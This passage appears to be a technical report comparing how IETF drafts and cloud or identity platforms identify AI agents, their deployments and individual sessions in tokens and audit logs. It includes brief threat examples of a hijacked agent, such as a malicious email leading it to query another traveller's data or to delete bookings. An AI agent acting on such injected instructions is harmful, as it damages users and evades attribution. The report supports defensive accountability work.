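An opaque identifier also does not prevent the tracking described earlier, because a service can recognise an unchanging random string as easily as a readable one.

For the support fleet, a readable deployment name and a random instance ID seem the best compromise, as in the draft's `foo-service/iid-…` example. An investigator can see which customer is involved, but a competitor can't count the sessions. This format may not suit an agent that does sensitive work for one person, because the deployment name alone could reveal who that person is or what they need help with.

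### One identifier for each agent

Kasselman and colleagues apply the Workload Identifier to AI agents. The six authors work for companies that include Amazon, OpenAI and Okta. Their model, the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), describes how existing standards fit together, without proposing a new protocol. Under AIMS, every agent must have "exactly one WIMSE identifier", which may be a SPIFFE name. WIMSE adopted the draft after its July 2026 version, and the IETF's status page lists draft-ietf-wimse-aims as its replacement. The group may still change the one-identifier rule.

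The rule's effect depends on what counts as an agent. Kasselman and colleagues define an agent as a workload that interacts repeatedly with a language model and a set of tools until it reaches a terminating condition. Since a workload can consist of many instances, the airline's whole deployment could be one agent with one identifier. Under the July text, authorisation decisions and audit records also rely on an identifier that stays stable for the lifetime of the workload identity, which suits a deployment better than a 15-minute conversation. In *Assembly Required*, an article about the draft, Lombardo says the identifier names "the agent workload", and separately describes agent instances that "spin up, fan out, terminate", most within seconds or minutes.

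Other parts of the draft point towards identifying the instance. A session, unlike a deployment, reaches a terminating condition when a traveller's refund is finished. Kasselman and colleagues also expect an agent to get its first credential soon after "deployment or instantiation", and they want the system that issues credentials to handle short-lived agents. Carleton, whose draft builds on AIMS, resolves this for one kind of platform by defining an agent as a hosted workload with its own identifier, context and configuration.

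Two operators could therefore follow the rule and keep very different logs. An entry for the deletion of record 4411 leaves about 21 candidates if the identifiers refer to deployments, but only one if they refer to sessions. A receiving service that knows only that the operator complies with AIMS can't tell which kind of identifier it is getting. The two readings of the rule give the same result only when each deployment has a single long-lived instance, as Carleton's agents in chat channels nearly do.

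The two readings treat helper agents differently. At the IETF's July meeting, Karthik Rampalli described helpers that act with the credentials of the agent that started them, so every request seems to come from the parent. On the finer reading, a helper that runs its own loop with a language model is an agent and should have its own identifier. On the coarser reading, the parent and its helpers may all be part of one workload, which would allow them to share an identifier. Lombardo asked how helpers could share a credential that requires proof of a private key. Rampalli's answer isn't in the minutes, but a helper in the same process as its parent may be able to use the parent's key without copying it.

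Some members of the group dispute the premise that agents are workloads. At the July meeting, one participant wanted to separate the two terms, and another opposed adopting the draft at that stage because it conflated definitions. A third said that not all agents are workloads and asked whether a program that has only a client ID and a secret counts as one. A month earlier, a chair speaking for himself asked what it looks like "when your agent looks like a workload", according to the minutes of an online meeting, IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026).

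Sheffer supports the draft but says the workload model fits poorly when a company buys or rents its agents from somebody else. The airline is in this position. It can't inspect the platform's machines and may have no way to put its own credentials into the agent, so the platform will probably issue the identifiers in the platform's trust domain. The platform also decides whether "an agent" means the airline's deployment or each conversation. If the airline wants to trace a deleted booking to one conversation, it would have to ask for that in its contract.

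AIMS requires each agent to have a single identifier, but Kasselman and colleagues allow its credentials to carry further attributes, such as metadata about the workload. A platform can therefore record both the instance and its deployment. It can make each instance the agent and attach the deployment as an attribute, or make the deployment the agent and attach the instance.

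## Access tokens that carry both deployment and instance

An access token can identify the application in one field and the running instance in another. Agent platforms commonly identify only the application, because all their agents share one client ID. McGuinness points out that a receiving service then can't limit or block a single agent, or attribute actions to it.

In McGuinness's hypothetical planner-agent breach, mentioned earlier, a company uses an agent whose vendor runs thousands of copies. At 14:32 one copy, acting for Alice, reads 80,000 customer records and sends them to an outside address. Every check passes because the token is valid and Alice had approved this kind of access. The log shows the client, the user, the permission and a fingerprint of the key that the copy used, but nobody can match the fingerprint to a copy. The company therefore can't tell whether the records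 were taken by Alice's own session or by a background helper that had picked up a stored token. The vendor could cut off this one customer, but only through a coordinated change of credentials, and it doesn't yet know whether other customers' copies are affected.

### Why instances are actors and not new clients

Giving each copy its own client ID seems the simplest fix. In *Client Instances of An Application*, a thread on the OAuth mailing list, Atkins (2013) preferred to give every instance of a client its own ID and a secret that it stores locally. In an early draft, Richer (2010) instead kept one client ID and added two request parameters to distinguish copies of the same application, to help users who had approved more than one.

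Atkins's preference makes sense for an app on a phone, which can register once and keep its secret for years. It works much worse for agents that last minutes. McGuinness estimates that 1,000 hosted agents, each starting five helpers a day, would generate about 1.8 million registrations a year. The support fleet, with 73 million sessions a year, would generate 40 times as many. Each registration is a record with its own credential and policy, and authorization servers are designed for administrators to manage a fairly short list of them.

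Users and administrators approve an application, and the approval is supposed to cover whichever copy is running. If every copy is a separate client, a receiving service can't easily see that thousands of clients are the same product, and it has nothing stable to attach the approval to. This is perhaps a bigger problem than the number of clients.

McGuinness therefore treats an instance as an actor. OAuth's token exchange standard already has a claim called `act`, which identifies a party acting on another's behalf. When planner-agent works for Alice, her name goes in the token's main subject field, `sub`, and the instance goes in `act`. All instances share the same client ID and the approvals attached to it.

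He also considered a new top-level field for the instance. It would be easier to read, but authorization servers, log systems and policy software would all need updates to support it. A token would also have two fields recording who acted, and they could conflict. Reusing `act` avoids the updates only for services that already read it. A service that ignores the field will keep logging only Alice and planner-agent, so its investigators still won't know which instance acted.

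### How a token comes to include the instance

*OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion* (McGuinness, 2026) divides the work between the client, an instance issuer and the authorization server. The instance issuer is a system the client trusts to vouch for its running copies. It may be the platform's control software or a workload identity system such as SPIFFE.

Setup happens once per client, in its registration, which lists the client's trusted issuers under `instance_issuers` and gives the location of each issuer's public keys. The registration can also restrict an issuer to vouching for certain instance names, such as those matching `spiffe://app.example.com/agent/*`. A similar prefix rule caused trouble for the airline's booking service, but here the authorization server applies the rule before it issues a token, so the booking service never has to parse the path.

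Each instance then gets its token as follows:

1. The issuer authenticates the running copy and checks that it belongs to the client it claims to belong to.
2. The issuer signs an assertion, a short document that contains the client ID, the instance's identifier, the authorization server it is meant for and an expiry time, ideally no more than five minutes away. The usual form of the assertion also contains a fingerprint of the instance's public key.
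3. The instance sends the assertion to the authorization server with an ordinary token request, such as the one that follows Alice's approval. It also signs a proof with its private key.
4. The authorization server looks up the client's registration and finds the issuer there. It checks the issuer's signature, compares the client ID and the key with those of the request, and rejects an assertion that somebody has already used.
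5. The authorization server issues an access token that contains the client ID, the instance's identifier and the key's fingerprint.
6. The instance signs a new proof with its private key whenever it uses the token, and the receiving service checks the proof against the fingerprint.

Comparing client IDs in step 4 matters when two clients rely on the same issuer. Without this check, a copy of one vendor's product could present its assertion in another product's token request.

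Anyone can generate a key, so a key by itself shows only that the same holder made two requests, not that the holder is a copy of planner-agent. Without a key, anyone who copied an assertion could use it. The first version of the draft, as McGuinness's blog post describes it, let each deployment decide whether to bind access tokens to keys. The June 2026 version requires it.

When an agent acts for a user, the token's `sub` field identifies the user, and `act.sub` (the `sub` field inside `act`) identifies the agent instance. When the agent acts on its own behalf, `sub` identifies the instance and there is no `act`.

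This difference could cause problems for the airline's booking service. Suppose the support agent changes bookings under the airline's own authority and the service has always matched its permission list against `sub`. After the switch, `sub` has a new value for every conversation, so the service refuses all the agent's requests. It would have to match the client ID instead and use `sub` only for logging. The drafts acknowledge this problem, and on one of the two routes described below, McGuinness forbids an authorization server to start adding instances to a client's tokens unless the client has agreed.

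These are individual proposals, and they are changing quickly. McGuinness has since replaced the June draft with one on client instance IDs, but the July agent profile still builds on the June draft.

### The agent profile, followed through one request

The agent profile adds fields that McGuinness thinks agents need beyond an instance name. Only `agent_instance_id` is required. The issuer, which the profile calls the Agent Attester, chooses this identifier and keeps it unchanged for the life of the instance. It must be unique among all the instances the issuer vouches for, across all clients. Optional fields describe the platform software, the main model and the computing environment.

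His example is an assistant that sorts the issues in Alice's project tracker. The tracker sits behind a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools. Alice approves the assistant once, for the application as a whole. The platform then starts instance `sess-9f2c`, gives it a key and signs an assertion that lasts five minutes. The authorization server returns a token that lasts 30 minutes and includes these fields:

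| Field | Value, shortened | What the tracker learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `sub` | alice@example.com | Whose authority the agent is using |
| `client_id` | …/assistant | Which registered application it is |
| `scope` | projects.read issues.write | What it may do |
| `act.iss` | attester.agents.example.com | Who vouches for the instance |
| `act.sub` | …/instances/sess-9f2c | Which instance it is |
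| `act.agent_model` | atlas, version 7.3 | Which model it mainly runs on |
| `cnf` | A key fingerprint | Which key the sender has to prove it holds |

With these fields the tracker can slow down `sess-9f2c` if it makes too many requests, without slowing the platform's other agents. It can ask for human confirmation before any agent deletes something. Its log can record that Alice updated issue 4711 through this instance running this model.

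In McGuinness's example, the tracker also requires model version 7 or higher before an agent may edit issues. But a helper in the example runs a model called scout, version 2.0, and the version numbers don't show whether scout 2.0 is older or weaker than atlas 7.3. The tracker would have to check the model's name as well, and the profile leaves model names to private agreement between the issuer and the services. The field also describes only the main model, as of when the issuer signed the token. An agent may send some of its work to other models, and if the platform upgrades the main one, a token already issued will still contain the old version.

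The helper in the example, `sess-a114`, summarises a long discussion. It has its own key and assertion, and it exchanges its parent's token for a read-only one. The new token still has Alice in `sub`, with the helper in `act` and the parent in a second `act` nested inside the helper's. A hijacked agent therefore can't hide its identity by working through helpers it starts, because its identifier appears in every token they get by exchange.

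That protection applies only to helpers that ask for their own tokens. A helper that uses its parent's token, as in the arrangement Rampalli described to the IETF, still appears in the log as the parent. The chain can also break when a helper runs on another company's platform, because the profile adds no rules for that case.

### Moving and revoking an instance

In McGuinness's example, the platform moves `sess-9f2c` to another machine and gives it a new key. Because the identifier doesn't depend on the key, the issuer signs a new assertion containing the same identifier, and the tracker's request limits and log continue as before.

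Many applications hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that gets them new access tokens without asking the user again. Under the profile, this token stays tied to the old key, so an instance that moves has to start a new grant or exchange another token. McGuinness counts this as one extra round trip for each change of key, which is negligible for an agent that moves once a week. But a support conversation that passes through nine replicas in 15 minutes could need about eight extra round trips if each replica has its own key. The platform could avoid this by keeping a conversation on one replica, or by having all the replicas send their proofs to a separate signing service that holds the conversation's key.

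To stop a misbehaving instance, the tracker reports its `act.sub`, the platform ends the session, and the authorization server revokes everything it has issued to that combination of issuer and instance. If the tracker checks tokens only by their signatures, a revoked token keeps working until it expires, which in the example can take 30 minutes, twice the support fleet's average session. The tracker can act faster if it keeps its own list of blocked instances, which it couldn't do with client IDs alone.

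The profile requires the authorization server to demand evidence of an instance on nearly every token request from a registered client. If evidence were optional, an instance could leave it out and get an ordinary token carrying only the client ID. Refresh requests are exempt. A client may also exempt types of request that its agents never make, but if an operator mistakenly exempts a type they do make, an instance can use it to get an ordinary token without evidence.

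### Which deployment, and which instance

The profile has no field for the customer. The client ID refers to the platform's application, and `agent_platform` refers to the software that runs the agents, so neither distinguishes the airline's support agent from the hotel's.

If the airline runs its own authorization server, the client registered there is the airline's, so the client ID works as a deployment identifier. But a booking company may serve many airlines from one authorization server, and then tokens for all of them contain the same client ID. The platform could register a client for each customer, which would take a manageable 100 registrations for the support fleet. This would also keep the customers' trust arrangements separate. Under a single client, any issuer on the list can vouch for any instance, whichever customer the instance serves.

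The definition of an instance is also less settled than the token makes it look. McGuinness's blog post excludes user sessions, because a session only connects a user to a running program, and allows one instance to serve many customers. By that definition, the support fleet's 50 replicas are its instances. The June draft lists sessions alongside processes and containers as possible instances, and the July profile uses a session in its example. An operator who followed the blog post could put a replica's name in `act.sub`, and the airline's investigator would be back to about 42 candidate conversations belonging to 34 customers.

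The profile warns about a similar problem. An issuer that gives one identifier to a whole pool of instances "silently collapses" them into one, and the authorization server can't detect this because the signature and fields are valid. McGuinness advises clients to list only issuers whose practices they have audited. A receiving service might notice a pool on its own if one identifier kept alternating between many keys, since an agent that has moved has no reason to go back to its old key. That wouldn't work if the whole pool shared a key.

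Okutomi's draft binds an agent's identity to its session. Such a scheme can't identify an agent by replica, because the name follows the conversation. For a 15-minute refund, the session and the instance are the same, so nothing is lost. But an agent that stays in a chat channel for months would get a new name with every task. If it read a hostile message on Monday and acted on it on Thursday, an investigator would need some further link between the two names to see that it was the same agent.

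### Who vouches for the instance

Everything in the assertion depends on the issuer. McGuinness separates three situations:

- The platform vouches for its own agents. The assertion then reflects the platform's bookkeeping, and the only safeguard is that the control software is separate from the agents.
- The issuer includes evidence from secure hardware about the environment that the agent runs in.
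- Somebody other than the platform vouches, such as a company that runs its agents on a rented platform.

The airline would want the third arrangement, but it's hard to see how the airline could provide it. To vouch for a conversation, the airline has to know that the conversation exists and which key it uses, and it learns both from the platform. Hardware evidence can show that a machine is running the expected software, but when one process serves many conversations, it doesn't show which of them made a call. The platform will probably be the issuer for most rented agents.

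In McGuinness's example, the platform generates each instance's key, so it could keep copies and act as any instance. The key still protects Alice from a thief who copies a token, and from other agents if the platform keeps their keys separate.

Agents that run on a user's own computer can use the same design. The program generates its key locally, the user logs in to the platform, and the platform signs an assertion for that session and key. The platform can vouch only that an authenticated account opened the session, not for the computer, which may be infected. Anyone who steals Alice's login can also get valid assertions for new agents in her name. McGuinness suggests limiting how many assertions an account can request and logging each request as carefully as token issuance.

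An authorization server needs a reason to trust the client's list of issuers. Some clients now publish their own registration details at a web address that also serves as their client ID, so the list comes from a party the server has never dealt with. A fraudster who names its own issuer can't use it against other clients, because that issuer can vouch only for the fraudster's instances. McGuinness still wants the server to check the issuers against its own list of approved ones, and he expects such lists to consist of well-known agent platforms. A new platform would have to get onto many companies' lists before its instance identifiers were widely trusted.

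A second way to deliver the same fields is meant for platforms that already use *Attestation-Based Client Authentication*, an OAuth working group draft that lets a copy of an application prove it is genuine. That draft identifies the copy by its key but doesn't define how the copy should appear in an access token, so McGuinness adds that definition. The client decides who may vouch for its instances when the assertion is used, but the authorization server decides when the attestation is used, and a mistake by the server could let an unwanted issuer create agents under the client's name.

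### The Workload Authorization Grant

Carleton's exploratory draft of August 2026 responds to the problem that the people who create agents usually can't set up credentials for them. McGuinness's design already avoids registering each instance, and Carleton's draft also avoids needing a key for each agent.

An administrator at Acme, the customer in Carleton's example, first sets the company's authorization server to trust the platform's issuer for Acme but not its issuers for other customers. Suppose agent `7f3d9a2e` is the Support Triage Agent in Acme's support channel. A manager created it this morning, and it now needs to read a ticket from one of Acme's customers.

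The platform signs a grant for the agent. Its issuer is the one the platform keeps for Acme, its subject is the agent's identifier, and its intended recipient is the authorization server that protects the ticket system. The grant also includes claims about the agent, which in this example place it in a group called `support`.

The authorization server has no record of `7f3d9a2e`, but it accepts the agent because the signature comes from the issuer that Acme's administrator approved and the trust domain is Acme's. It then looks up the agent's permissions in a table that Acme maintains, which might allow agents in the `support` group to read and label tickets but not delete them. It issues a token with those permissions, without the manager having to ask IT for anything. The ticket system can log the full identifier and attribute the agent's work to it.

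When the manager deletes the agent, the platform stops signing grants for it. Tokens already issued expire, and no account remains at the ticket system unless the ticket system made one. The platform never gives `7f3d9a2e` to another agent, so a block or special permission set for that identifier can't apply to a later agent.

Acceptance on first sight removes the delay that made a permission list of individual instances impractical for the booking service. It also prevents Acme's security team from refusing an agent before it arrives. The team instead controls the table, which assigns permissions by group. If the platform lets any manager move an agent into the `finance` group, any manager can give an agent that group's permissions at every service that trusts the platform. Acme would have to guard group membership on the platform as carefully as it guards permissions in its own systems.

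For the support fleet, the platform could give the airline's whole deployment one identifier or give each conversation its own. Issuing 200,000 identifiers a day would be little trouble for the platform, since each takes only a signature. The services that receive them might have more trouble. Some may create a user account for each unfamiliar subject, and they would accumulate thousands of accounts with no signal that the agents behind them had finished. The design fits Carleton's long-lived channel agents better, since each is a single instance with a lasting name.

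### What each design costs and what it protects

Agents in Carleton's design have no keys, so a hijacked agent has no private key to reveal, but nobody can bind a token to a particular agent either. The platform could bind tokens to a key of its own, which would stop an outsider from using a stolen token but wouldn't separate two agents on the platform from each other. The platform's signing key becomes the main target for theft, because a thief who had it could create agents at will, in any group, for every customer whose issuer used that key. Separate issuers therefore limit the damage only if they also have separate keys.

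The table compares the two designs with the ordinary practice of one shared client.

| | One shared client ID | Client Instance Assertion with the agent profile | Workload Authorization Grant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds keys | The platform, usually one credential | The platform, the issuer and every instance | The platform only |
| What a thief can do with a stolen access token | Use it until it expires, unless it is bound to a key | Nothing without the instance's private key | Use it until it expires, unless it is bound to the platform's key |
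| Setup for each new agent | None | A key and a signed assertion | A signed grant |
| What the receiving service can log | Client and user | Client, user, instance and any parent agents | Customer, agent and asserted properties |
| What it can block | The client or the user | One instance | One agent, or everything in a group |
| Reliance on the platform's honesty about which agent acted | Complete | Complete if the platform is the issuer, otherwise less | Complete |

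The last row should worry a customer most. A platform that wanted to hide which conversation deleted record 4411 could sign a false assertion as easily as a false grant. The signatures do make it harder for the platform to change its account later, because the receiving service logs the identifier at the time of the call. The platform would therefore have to lie before anyone knew there was an incident.

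Some of Carleton's design could be added to McGuinness's. A client may list several issuers, so a platform could run one for each customer and keep a single client ID. When an agent acts on a user's behalf, `act.iss` in its token would then identify the customer and `act.sub` the conversation. The booking service could match the client and the issuer exactly and log the rest. The gap remains for agents that act without a user, because their tokens have no `act`. If the platform builds each instance's identifier from its issuer's address, as McGuinness recommends, a person reading the log could still recognise the customer, but a permission rule would have to match part of the identifier, with the drawbacks of prefixes.

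## What agent platforms and the organisations using them do

McGuinness's and Carleton's designs are still drafts. The platforms that companies already use give each deployed agent a lasting identity and treat the session as a label, which usually stays in the operator's own records. A service at another company can therefore identify the deployment at best, and sometimes receives only an API key.

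### Microsoft's blueprints and agent identities

Microsoft Entra Agent ID, the part of Microsoft's directory that covers agents, uses two main kinds of record. A blueprint is a template that holds the credentials and shared policy for one kind of agent. An agent identity belongs to a blueprint and has its own ID and permissions, but no credentials of its own. The software authenticates with the blueprint's credentials and receives a token for the agent identity. When the agent works for a signed-in user, the token's subject is the user and its actor is the agent identity. McGuinness would instead put the running instance in the actor field.

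Microsoft advises one blueprint per trust boundary, meaning a group of agents that share a runtime, secrets, files and network, so that a break-in at one would probably reach them all. Within a blueprint, the default is one agent identity for each "logical agent". Microsoft illustrates this with several patterns:

| Pattern | Records | Microsoft's example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | One blueprint, one identity | An assistant built with a low-code tool |
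| Roles in one system | One blueprint, one identity per role | Three retail agents for store stock, product comparison and supplier stock |
| Roles across platforms or teams | One blueprint per trust boundary | A coordinating agent that calls agents run by other teams |
| Per user, department or environment | One blueprint, tens to low hundreds of identities | An audit agent for each department |
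| Temporary | An identity created for one interaction and then deleted | A coordinating agent that deals with a maintenance system |
| Digital worker | One blueprint, one identity, one user account | An AI sales representative with a mailbox and a human manager |

The support fleet fits the department pattern, with one identity for each of its 100 customers. The airline's agent would have its own permissions, and the operator could disable it without affecting the hotel's. But all 100 identities would depend on the blueprint's credentials. If every replica can use those credentials, an attacker who takes over one replica can request tokens for any customer. Separate identities keep the customers' permissions and log entries apart but don't limit the damage from such a break-in. To be safe from it, the airline would need its own blueprint and its own replicas.

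Every agent identity also needs a sponsor, a person or group accountable for the agent's purpose. Microsoft recommends that sponsors confirm every six to 12 months that each agent is still needed. A manager at the airline could do this for its support agent, but nobody could do it for a refund conversation that ended after 15 minutes. The fleet would also need sponsors for 200,000 new conversations a day. This is a good reason to keep sessions out of the directory, even if it had room for them.

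### What Microsoft advises against

Microsoft advises against creating a separate agent identity for each replica, memory store or meeting. Its reasons differ, and some are stronger than others.

Replicas can all run under one identity at the same time. Microsoft says that giving each replica its own identity would add directory records "without any audit, access control, or accountability benefit". If the support fleet gave every replica a separate identity for each customer, it would have 5,000 records instead of 100.

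Microsoft makes a similar argument about memory. Agents typically share one data store, and the application filters the results by session ID, so Microsoft sees no security benefit in separate identities. This is right as long as ordinary code applies the filter. But if the language model writes the session ID into its own queries, a malicious email could cause it to request another traveller's history. The store couldn't reject that request when both sessions present the same identity, but it could if each session had its own.

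Microsoft says that giving each short-lived object, such as a meeting or document, its own identity isn't practical in a directory today because there would be too many. It recommends a shared identity, with session or context identifiers kept in the application. Its temporary pattern does give a single interaction its own identity, which limits the time a hijacked agent can do harm to the length of the task, so Microsoft accepts an identity for each task when volumes are low. It warns that creating one while the agent is running causes an unpredictable delay.

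Microsoft's guides can confuse readers because they appear to use "instance" in two senses. The best-practice guide recommends "a unique identity per agent instance", while the design guide says that many instances of the same agent can share one identity. In the best-practice guide, an instance is apparently an agent created from a blueprint, such as the airline's support agent, whereas in the design guide it is a running copy of the code.

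Microsoft has also tried nesting in a research prototype that connects Google's cloud to Entra. The SPIFFE names in Microsoft's *Google Cloud Federation* have the form `spiffe://gcp.aim.microsoft.com/ests/bp/<bp-oid>/aid/<agent-oid>`, where the two placeholders stand for the blueprint's ID and the agent's. A receiving service could tell from the name which agents share a blueprint, but the path has no segment for a session.

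### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

When an operator deploys an agent on AgentCore, the platform creates a workload identity for it, according to AWS's *Understanding workload identities*. AWS intends this identity to stay the same whether the agent calls Amazon's services or uses a token or key for third-party services.

AgentCore separates sessions better than most platforms do. AWS's *microVMs* describes how each session runs in its own microVM, a small virtual machine with its own memory and files, which AWS destroys when the session ends. This makes it harder for an agent in one session to steal another session's keys than if both ran in one process. A credential for each session would therefore provide real protection, but AgentCore doesn't issue one. When an agent isn't acting for a user, the request described in AWS's *GetWorkloadAccessToken* has a single field, the workload's name, so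 all of that workload's sessions get their tokens under the same name.

The session ID is a string of at least 33 characters, normally chosen by the operator's application. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* warns that AgentCore does not check which user a session belongs to. If a faulty application reused one ID for two travellers, their conversations would share a machine and a log label. AWS's sample ID, `user-123456-conversation-12345678`, contains a user number, so an operator that copied this format would reveal user numbers to anyone who saw the label. AWS suggests a random UUID as an alternative.

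A session ID can also outlast the agent's memory. By default, AgentCore stops a session's machine after 15 minutes without activity. If a traveller comes back after 20 minutes, the next message starts a new machine under the same session ID. Unless the operator has set up persistent storage or saved the conversation elsewhere, the agent that answers has none of the earlier history, so two instances share one identifier. An investigator who assumed that the agent that deleted record 4411 remembered the start of the conversation could look for the cause in the wrong place.

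In August 2026 AWS added a second way to run agents, on ordinary virtual machines, with sessions of up to 14 days. InfoQ's *Multi Agent Collaboration Gets Persistent Compute in Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) reports that the identity model stayed the same. A two-week session at the support agent's pace would make about 54,000 tool calls, enough to build its own track record, but its credentials would still identify only the deployed agent.

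AgentCore numbers the versions of each agent and creates a new version whenever the container image, network settings or protocol settings change. An operator that logged the version number with the session ID would have something close to a medical device's lot number. However, instructions that the agent loads from outside the container could change without a new version.

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* recommends a dedicated role for each type of agent and advises against sharing a service account among several agents. If a parent agent takes on a helper's role directly, AWS advises including the parent's identifier in the role's session name so that Amazon's activity log shows the connection. Agents that call each other through AgentCore have no such chain of roles, and AWS advises passing a correlation identifier in their messages. An investigator can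 reconstruct which agent called which only if the software passed that identifier on every time.

For outside services such as Slack or GitHub, AgentCore supplies an OAuth token or an API key. Slack could identify the application from the token, and perhaps a user, but not the session that made the call.

### Google Cloud and Kubernetes

Google Cloud gives each deployed agent a SPIFFE name derived from the ID of the resource that hosts it. The last segment of a typical name identifies the agent, as in `…/reasoningEngines/my-test-agent`. The matching certificate lasts 24 hours, and Google renews it automatically. Google also ties access tokens to the certificate, so someone who steals a token can't use it from another machine.

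An operator can update an agent's code without changing its name. If the operator deletes the agent and deploys an identical one, the replacement gets a new resource ID and so a new name. The old permissions don't apply to the replacement, and they stay in the policy as inactive entries until somebody removes them. If the airline carelessly redeployed its support agent this way, the agent would lose access to the booking records and its history would be split between two names.

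Google also avoids the problems of matching the start of a path. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* describes how an operator can grant a role to all agents in a project or organisation by referring to an attribute that Google maintains. Google suggests giving every agent the common permissions this way, and granting access to sensitive data only to individual agents.

Google's logs record both the agent and the user when the agent acts for somebody, but only the agent when it acts on its own authority. If the airline's agent deletes record 4411 on its own authority, the identities in the log narrow the source of the deletion to an average of 21 conversations. If the log also names a user, they narrow it to that person's conversations, usually one. For external tools, Google's credential manager, like Amazon's, retrieves an OAuth token or an API key, so the agent's SPIFFE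 name appears in Google's records but not in the outside service's.

Kubernetes identifies software by both service account and pod (one or more containers that run together, here one replica). The replicas of an application normally share one service account, which lasts until somebody deletes it and to which administrators grant permissions. The token that Kubernetes issues to each pod has the account as its subject and includes the pod's name and unique ID in a separate field. Kubernetes also records the pod in its own audit log. Any outside service that accepts these tokens can therefore record which replica called, although the operator has registered only one account. This is a nested identifier, but the finer part identifies a process. An operator that started a pod for every conversation would get instance identifiers without extra work, whereas the support fleet, with 50 shared replicas,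 would get only the replica names that were of little use to the investigator.

### Okta and Snowflake

Okta sells directories that companies use to manage employees' logins across many applications. A company registers each agent in the directory and assigns it a human owner, according to Okta's *Manage AI agents*. The agent's client ID identifies it in token requests, according to an Okta support article.

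Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026) reports a test of what this registration adds. An agent that helps employees with pay questions connects to a finance system that has three permissions: reading one's own salary, reading everybody's, and changing salaries. Charlie, an engineer, may only read his own. Alice, who plans compensation, may read everybody's but not change them. Bob, in the finance chief's office, may do all three. Okta set up the agent in two ways, first as an ordinary service application that exchanged the user's token for one of its own, and then as a registered agent using Cross-App Access, a newer method that Okta helped to design.

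When the agent ran as a service application, it got every permission it asked for, so Charlie's agent could read and change all salaries, and Alice's could change them. When it ran as a registered agent, it was refused whenever the request exceeded the user's own permissions. Bob's requests succeeded either way.

The test changed both the identity model and the method of getting the token, although Okta says that only the identity model changed. The registered agent did better because the server checked what the user was allowed to do. A server that ran the same check during an ordinary token exchange would presumably also have refused Charlie. The test is therefore good evidence for checking the user's permissions, but weaker evidence for registering the agent.

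Okta's signed statements identify the agent and the user but not the conversation. Okta published the statements that the registered agent used in three refused requests, two for Charlie and one for Alice, and the agent's ID is the same in all three. If Charlie had two conversations open at once, the agent would present his name and the same ID in both. Each statement has its own serial number, but only Okta and the operator could link a statement to its conversation.

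Okta argues that an identity from an agent platform is not enough, because it is outside the company's own directory and doesn't reflect what the user is allowed to do. Okta sells directories, so it has an interest in that argument, but the problem is real. An airline that rents an agent on AgentCore and registers it in Okta has two identifiers for one deployment, and its investigators need a record that connects the two.

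Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data, has to decide what to record about the agents that connect to it. Snowflake's *Agent identity* distinguishes two cases. An agent that works on its own gets a special type of user account, and an operator could create one for each deployment. When an agent works for a person, the database session belongs to that person and Snowflake marks it as agent-driven. Administrators can then hide sensitive columns from any agent, even when the user can see them.

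Snowflake's query history has an agent type column, which uses the single value `EXTERNAL_AGENT` for all outside agents. The record of which data each query touched also lists the chain of agents from the nearest to the one at the top, with an ID and name for some of them. For a hijacked conversation, this record might identify the airline's agent, but Snowflake doesn't describe a field for the agent's own session.

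Snowflake can still limit what an agent may do in a single task. An application can exchange a user's credential for a token that covers only that task and caps the agent's permissions. For example, an agent handling one personnel case could get a token restricted to the data the case needs. Snowflake can enforce this restriction without knowing which instance holds the token, so it can set permissions more finely than it identifies agents.

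The table shows what each system offers by default for an agent that runs on it or connects through it.

| System | What has a lasting identity | Where the session or instance appears | What an outside service can see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Each logical agent | The application's records, unless the operator creates a temporary identity | Agent identity, and the user if there is one |
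| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Each deployed agent | Session ID chosen by the application | An OAuth application or API key |
| Google Cloud | Each deployed agent | Outside the identity | An OAuth application or API key |
| Okta | Each registered agent | The application's records | Registered agent and user |
| Snowflake | Each agent user account | Outside the agent's identity | Snowflake is the receiving service, and sees an account or user and an agent type |
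| Kubernetes | Each service account | Pod name in the token, which identifies a replica | Service account and pod, if it accepts Kubernetes tokens |

### The dispute over replicas

Microsoft says that giving replicas separate identities brings no audit benefit, while McGuinness says that an investigator can't attribute an action when all copies of an agent share a client ID. Much of this apparent disagreement disappears once replicas are distinguished from conversations.

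Microsoft is mostly right about replicas. In the support fleet, a replica's name was useful only alongside the deployment's name, and the operator can get the replica's name from a log field, as in Kubernetes, without keeping 5,000 directory records.

McGuinness doesn't want more directory records either. Microsoft's objection applies to his design only if an operator counts replicas as instances, which the definition in his blog post allows.

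Microsoft and McGuinness also both want some identifier for each conversation. Microsoft would keep it in the application, and McGuinness would put it in the token sent to the receiving service. When one company runs both the agent and the service it calls, the choice makes little difference to an investigator, who can read both logs.

Now suppose the booking records belong to a different company, which sees that the airline's agent deleted record 4411 at 14:09. The airline's agent makes nearly one tool call a second, so if the two companies' clocks disagree by up to five seconds, about nine calls could be the deletion. The platform can probably pick out the right one, because its own log should contain the record number, and then look up the session. So an outside company can often trace the action afterwards if the platform cooperates and kept the details of each call.

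If the hijacked conversation keeps deleting bookings, the booking company can't block that conversation alone, so it has to block the airline's whole agent or wait for the platform to act. It also has to accept the platform's account of which conversation was responsible. A session field in the platform's log solves neither problem, because the field never leaves the platform.

The booking company would see Microsoft's temporary identities if it accepted Entra's tokens, since the token identifies the agent. These identities suit a few hundred delicate tasks a day better than 200,000 refund conversations. Outside services could instead accept identities that the operator's own system issues. Lombardo reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake have all built ways for software to log in with such credentials instead of permanent keys. An operator could then identify agents more finely without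 creating a directory account for each identity, but the service would still have to accept and record those identities.

### Surveys of practice

Figures on what organisations do are much weaker evidence than the platforms' documentation. The most widely circulated one comes from a survey by Gravitee, which sells software for managing APIs. According to Claw Times, the survey found that only 22% of organisations treat AI agents as "independent, identity-bearing entities". Collab365's *Okta launches identity controls for AI agents* (2026) describes what is apparently the same figure as the share of organisations that properly govern agent identities.

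These are different claims, because a company that registered every agent but never reviewed any of them would count under one description and not the other. Both articles covered the launch of Okta's product for agents, so the number was also presented as part of a case for buying something. Under either description, a company that gave its whole support product one identity would count the same as one that gave each conversation its own. The survey is at most a rough sign that many companies still run agents under a person's account or a shared key.

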